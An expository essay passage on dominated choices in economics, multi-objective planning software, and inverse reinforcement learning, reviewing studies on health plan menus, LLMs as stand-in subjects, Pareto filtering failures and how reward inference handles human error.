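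A model can also keep a utility function that respects dominance but limit what people know about their options. If only 30% of employees look at the best health plan on a long menu, at least 70% will choose another plan, even if everyone who sees the best plan takes it. Another version assumes that everyone looks at every plan but many people misunderstand what the plans would cost them. Both versions can fit the same violation rate, so the rate alone doesn't show which is right. The experiments with shorter menus and clearer explanations support the second version for health plans.

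Choices pooled from many people can make it hard to tell such models apart. Si gives an example from an experiment on snacks, in which 84% of choices favoured KitKat over M&M's, 58% favoured M&M's over fruit snacks and 61% favoured KitKat over fruit snacks. In the logit model, KitKat should beat fruit snacks by more than it beats M&M's, since fruit snacks are the least popular of the three. An analyst might conclude that chocolate and fruit are hard to compare. But a population in which everybody chooses consistently can produce the same figures:

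| Ranking, best first | Share of people |
|---|---|
| KitKat, M&M's, fruit snacks | 58% |
| Fruit snacks, KitKat, M&M's | 23% |
| Fruit snacks, M&M's, KitKat | 16% |
| KitKat, fruit snacks, M&M's | 3% |

Si therefore judges a model by how often it fits real data and how often it fails to fit randomly generated data. The second test matters because a model that could fit any data makes no predictions. Models based on mixed tastes did better on both tests than models based on hard comparisons, for choices between snacks and for judgements of how similar two images are.

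Neither dataset involves dominance, but the same ambiguity affects violation rates. If 30% of people choose a dominated option, each person might choose it 30% of the time, or 30% of them might always choose it. If everyone is asked twice, 9% will choose it both times in the first case and 30% in the second. Researchers have to ask the same people repeatedly to find out which is true, as Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues did.

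Some researchers use language models as a cheap substitute for human subjects. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) gave what amounts to a test of dominance to GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5, which newer models have since overtaken. The prompt described two currencies that exchange one for one, and said that people slightly prefer one of them. The models then chose between a safe amount in one currency and a lottery that always paid 10 units, in one currency or the other. They chose the safe amount more often when it was in the favoured currency, even when it was only 5 or 8 units, though this tendency weakened as the amount fell.

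In another of Yechiam and Tarabeih's experiments, language models became more loss averse after reading research that reported strong loss aversion in people, even though the text described it as a bias. A language model that chooses G− may therefore be imitating published results, in which case its choice would not be independent evidence of what people do.

### When software removes dominated options

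Many planning problems involve several goals. A reservoir operator, for example, may want to generate power, supply farmers with water and prevent floods. Engineers often combine such goals into a single score and adjust the weights until the results look acceptable. In *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) object that engineers then have to guess at trade-offs that the people responsible for the decision should make. In multi-objective planning, the software instead works out a set of good plans and lets the user pick one.

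To keep the set small, the software discards dominated plans. Hayes, Verstraeten and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance*, state the assumption that justifies this. If Vᵢ(π) is the result of plan π on objective i, then

if Vᵢ(π) ≥ Vᵢ(π′) for every i, and Vᵢ(π) > Vᵢ(π′) for at least one i, then u(V(π)) > u(V(π′)) for every possible u.

The user's utility function u is unknown, but the software is designed on the assumption that u rises with every objective. Without any information about the user's priorities, it can then rule out plans that no such user would want.

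When the assumption holds, this protects people from their own mistakes. An employer could remove every health plan that costs more than another at every level of medical spending and offers nothing extra. Employees who don't understand deductibles could no longer lose money by choosing one of those plans, and employees who do understand them wouldn't lose any option they wanted.

Even if utility rises with every objective, the software can go wrong by comparing average results. Hayes and colleagues use an example with two objectives, x₁ and x₂, and the utility function u = x₁² + x₂²:

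| | Possible results | Average result | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | 50%: (4, 3); 50%: (2, 3) | (3, 3) | 19.0 |
| Lottery 2 | 90%: (1, 3); 10%: (10, 2) | (1.9, 2.9) | 19.4 |

Lottery 1 has the better average on both objectives, so software that compared averages would discard lottery 2. But someone with this utility function who will play only once prefers lottery 2, because of its small chance of a 10. For one-time decisions, Hayes and colleagues therefore propose a rule based on first-order stochastic dominance.

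The assumption fails if the designers leave out something the user cares about, such as a friend downstairs who makes a smaller, more expensive flat worth renting. It also fails if more of something is better only up to a point. *Ordering Is Not Deciding* (Özer and Wolfert, 2026) presents six design problems constructed to show this second kind of failure. In three of them, the software discarded the design that people liked best.

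Suppose offices are available at every combination of rent from £1,000 to £2,000 a month and temperature from 16 to 26 degrees. A tenant wants the lowest rent and 21 degrees. If the software treats warmth as good, it keeps only the £1,000 office at 26 degrees, and if it treats warmth as bad, it keeps only the £1,000 office at 16 degrees. Treating high rent as good would leave only a £2,000 office, so no combination of directions keeps the office the tenant wants.

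The same thing can happen when two people disagree, even if each of them always wants more of a feature or always wants less. In another of the problems, the first person benefits less and less from each increase in a feature, while the second minds each increase more and more, so the best compromise is somewhere in the middle. Both people also have the same ideal level of a second feature. The design that combines this level with the compromise lies in the interior of the possible designs, where every filter discards it. When Özer and Wolfert replaced the curved preferences for the first feature with straight-line ones, the best design moved to the edge and survived.

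Özer and Wolfert conclude that designers should measure people's preferences first and then search for the design with the highest combined score, using a method they advocate. They built their problems to show that filtering can fail, and they don't claim that it fails in half of real projects. Their examples don't count against dominance itself. If the software scored closeness to the ideal temperature, as with sugar in tea, the tenant's favourite would dominate all the others. In general, if every weight is positive, the option with the highest weighted sum of people's scores can't be dominated on those scores. The filter failed because it compared degrees instead of how much people liked them. To fix it, designers need to know each person's ideal temperature before they discard anything, but not how much rent the person would pay to get it.

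Measures of how rational people are also depend on what counts as an objective. In *Gamifying optimization*, Candelieri, Ponti and Archetti (2021) had 14 players search for the highest point on each of ten hidden surfaces. On each turn, a player chose a location and saw its score. Players could choose a location near earlier successes, where they could expect a better score, or learn more by trying an unexplored area. Candelieri and colleagues called a choice Pareto rational if it was on or near the Pareto frontier, the set of locations that no other location beats on both expected improvement and uncertainty.

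Candelieri and colleagues calculated how far the players' results were from an ideal in which every choice is Pareto rational. The average distance was between 4.4 and 5.5 steps of about ten percentage points each, depending on the measure of uncertainty, so roughly half of the choices seem to have been off the Pareto frontier. On some surfaces, players left the frontier more often towards the end of a game. The researchers suggest that players got frustrated and searched almost at random, but they inferred this from the scores rather than measuring stress.

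The measured distance from the frontier depends heavily on how the researchers define uncertainty. On one surface, it was 5.23 when they used the standard deviation of a statistical model's predictions, but zero when they used a measure based on distance from earlier choices, even though the players' choices were the same. The study therefore measures how well people's searches fit particular definitions, and players who left the frontier may have been pursuing something those definitions omit.

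### Error or hidden aim

Inverse reinforcement learning software infers people's goals, called a reward function, from what they do. According to Rawat and Rust, the largest published application used 110 million trips from Google Maps to learn how travellers weigh time, distance, safety and scenery, and it improved the quality of route recommendations by 16–24%. Dominated choices show why such software needs an assumption about how people's goals lead to their actions.

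Suppose that someone can have a ticket worth £10 or one worth £9, and takes the £9 ticket every time. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which is the rule that turns the reward into actions. Here are four pairs that fit this person's behaviour perfectly:

| Explanation | Value of £10 ticket | Value of £9 ticket | How the person chooses | What a helper should give them |
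|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | 10 | 9 | Misreads the prizes and takes the smaller one | £10 ticket |
| Hidden aim | 0 | 1 | Takes the ticket they value more | £9 ticket |
| No preference | 0 | 0 | Takes the £9 ticket out of habit | Either |
| Self-defeating | 0 | −1 | Takes the ticket they value less | £10 ticket |

Watching the person choose a thousand more times wouldn't help us tell the four explanations apart, because they all predict the same choice every time. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function fits any behaviour if we can choose the planner freely. They add that a system with no information beyond the behaviour can't rule out a reward function under which its own actions would lose at least half as much reward as the worst possible mistake.

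Preferring the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour doesn't favour a realistic account of their goals and biases. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward and the planner. The habit explanation is among the simplest because it needs little more than a list of what the person does, while a realistic account takes a longer program. Reversing both the reward and the planner, so that the person wants the opposite and always fails to get it, makes the program hardly any longer. Some assumption about what people want, or about how they make mistakes, therefore has to come from outside the data.

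Most systems make that assumption by using the logit model with a fixed β. With lotteries G+ and G−, this leads to odd conclusions. Suppose that β = 1 and that G− has some hidden attraction worth h pounds, in addition to an average payoff that is 40p lower. Treating the group as a single person, we can find h from

ln[P(G−)/P(G+)] = h − 0.40.

When 68% choose G−, h is about £1.15. When the lotteries are lined up and 18% choose it, h is about −£1.12. The system's estimates imply that people would pay more than a pound to have G− in one display and more than a pound to avoid it in the other. We reject this because we assume that people don't care about the layout for its own sake, which is sensible but can't be proved from the choices alone.

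Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors the logit model can tolerate. The model still identifies the best actions for people who don't behave exactly as it assumes, provided they take those actions more often than any others. This condition holds when people usually choose the better option and occasionally slip, but it fails for G+ and G− in the merged display, where most people choose the worse lottery. The system can recover how people rank all possible courses of action only if their behaviour follows the logit formula, though the system may assume the wrong β.

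A system that assumes people always act optimally has no margin for error. Skalse and Abate also prove that the logit model loses its guarantee if the analyst is wrong about what each action leads to. The same mathematics applies when the person, rather than the analyst, is wrong about this, as when employees misunderstand their health insurance.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, later found that a very small mistake in the assumed model can lead to a very large one in the inferred reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that a model closely related to logit can explain any behaviour that gives every action some chance of being chosen. The model will always return a reward function for such behaviour, so a good fit doesn't show that the function is the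 person's own.

### Methods that learn how people err

Three recent methods supply the missing information in different ways:

| | What the system starts with | What it infers | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwarzer and colleagues | Examples of behaviour with known goals | Goals of new people | New people err like those in the examples |
| Banerjee and colleagues | The person's goals | What the person ignores | The goals and the model of attention are right |
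| *Robots That Know What to Ask* | Behaviour before and after a prompt | Goals, and errors in each case | The prompt changes attention but not goals |

In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) infer people's goals without modelling their errors. They use examples of behaviour from tasks with known goals to train one neural network to summarize the behaviour and another to predict the reward in any situation. If people with a particular goal usually make a particular mistake, the system can learn to treat the mistake as evidence of the goal. Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the inferences become as good as the behaviour allows. The method also came close to the highest possible score on an earlier test with suboptimal behaviour.

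The proof requires new behaviour to come from the same distribution as the examples. A system trained on people choosing between merged lotteries could learn that those who want money usually choose G−. If it were then given choices from the ticket-by-ticket display, it might infer from a choice of G+ that the person wants something else. The researchers also have to know the goals in the training examples. For the lotteries, they would have to assume from the start that participants wanted the money.

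Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, take the goals as given and infer what a person overlooks. In their model, a driver attends to some set of objects C and plans as if nothing else were on the road. The probability of attending to that set is proportional to

e^(V(C) − |C| + H(C)),

where V(C) is how well the resulting plan really works, |C| is the number of objects in the set, and H(C) represents habits such as ignoring ice. A driver with a moderate tendency to ignore ice crosses one icy patch and avoids another that is more dangerous. A driver with a strong tendency crosses both and risks hitting parked cars. If the system assumed full attention, it might conclude that this driver doesn't mind crashing.

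Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers with different habits and tried to infer those habits from the drivers' routes. This worked best for habits that did little harm, such as ignoring traffic cones. Ignoring parked cars was harder to detect, because hitting one does so much harm that the simulated drivers mostly paid attention to them anyway. They also applied the method to simulated drivers in traffic scenes recorded by Waymo, but these experiments don't show whether it would identify the habits of real people.

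*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes a system that gathers new evidence by directing people's attention. People first demonstrate a task without guidance and may neglect some of its features. Someone guiding a robot arm, for example, might concentrate on speed and forget to keep a cup upright. The system then points out the features that the first demonstrations left unclear and asks for more demonstrations. It fits a single reward function to both sets but gives each set its own β for every feature, so it can treat the neglect of the cup as inattention.

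For the lotteries, this would mean showing people G+ and G− in the merged display, then ticket by ticket, and assuming that they wanted the same thing both times. If someone switched to G+, the system could treat the first choice as an error. If they still chose G−, it would have some evidence of a hidden aim, though they might also have misunderstood the second display. The method depends on the prompt being neutral. A person who hears a robot mention the cup may start keeping it upright because they think the robot's designers want them to, and the system would then wrongly infer that they prefer it upright.
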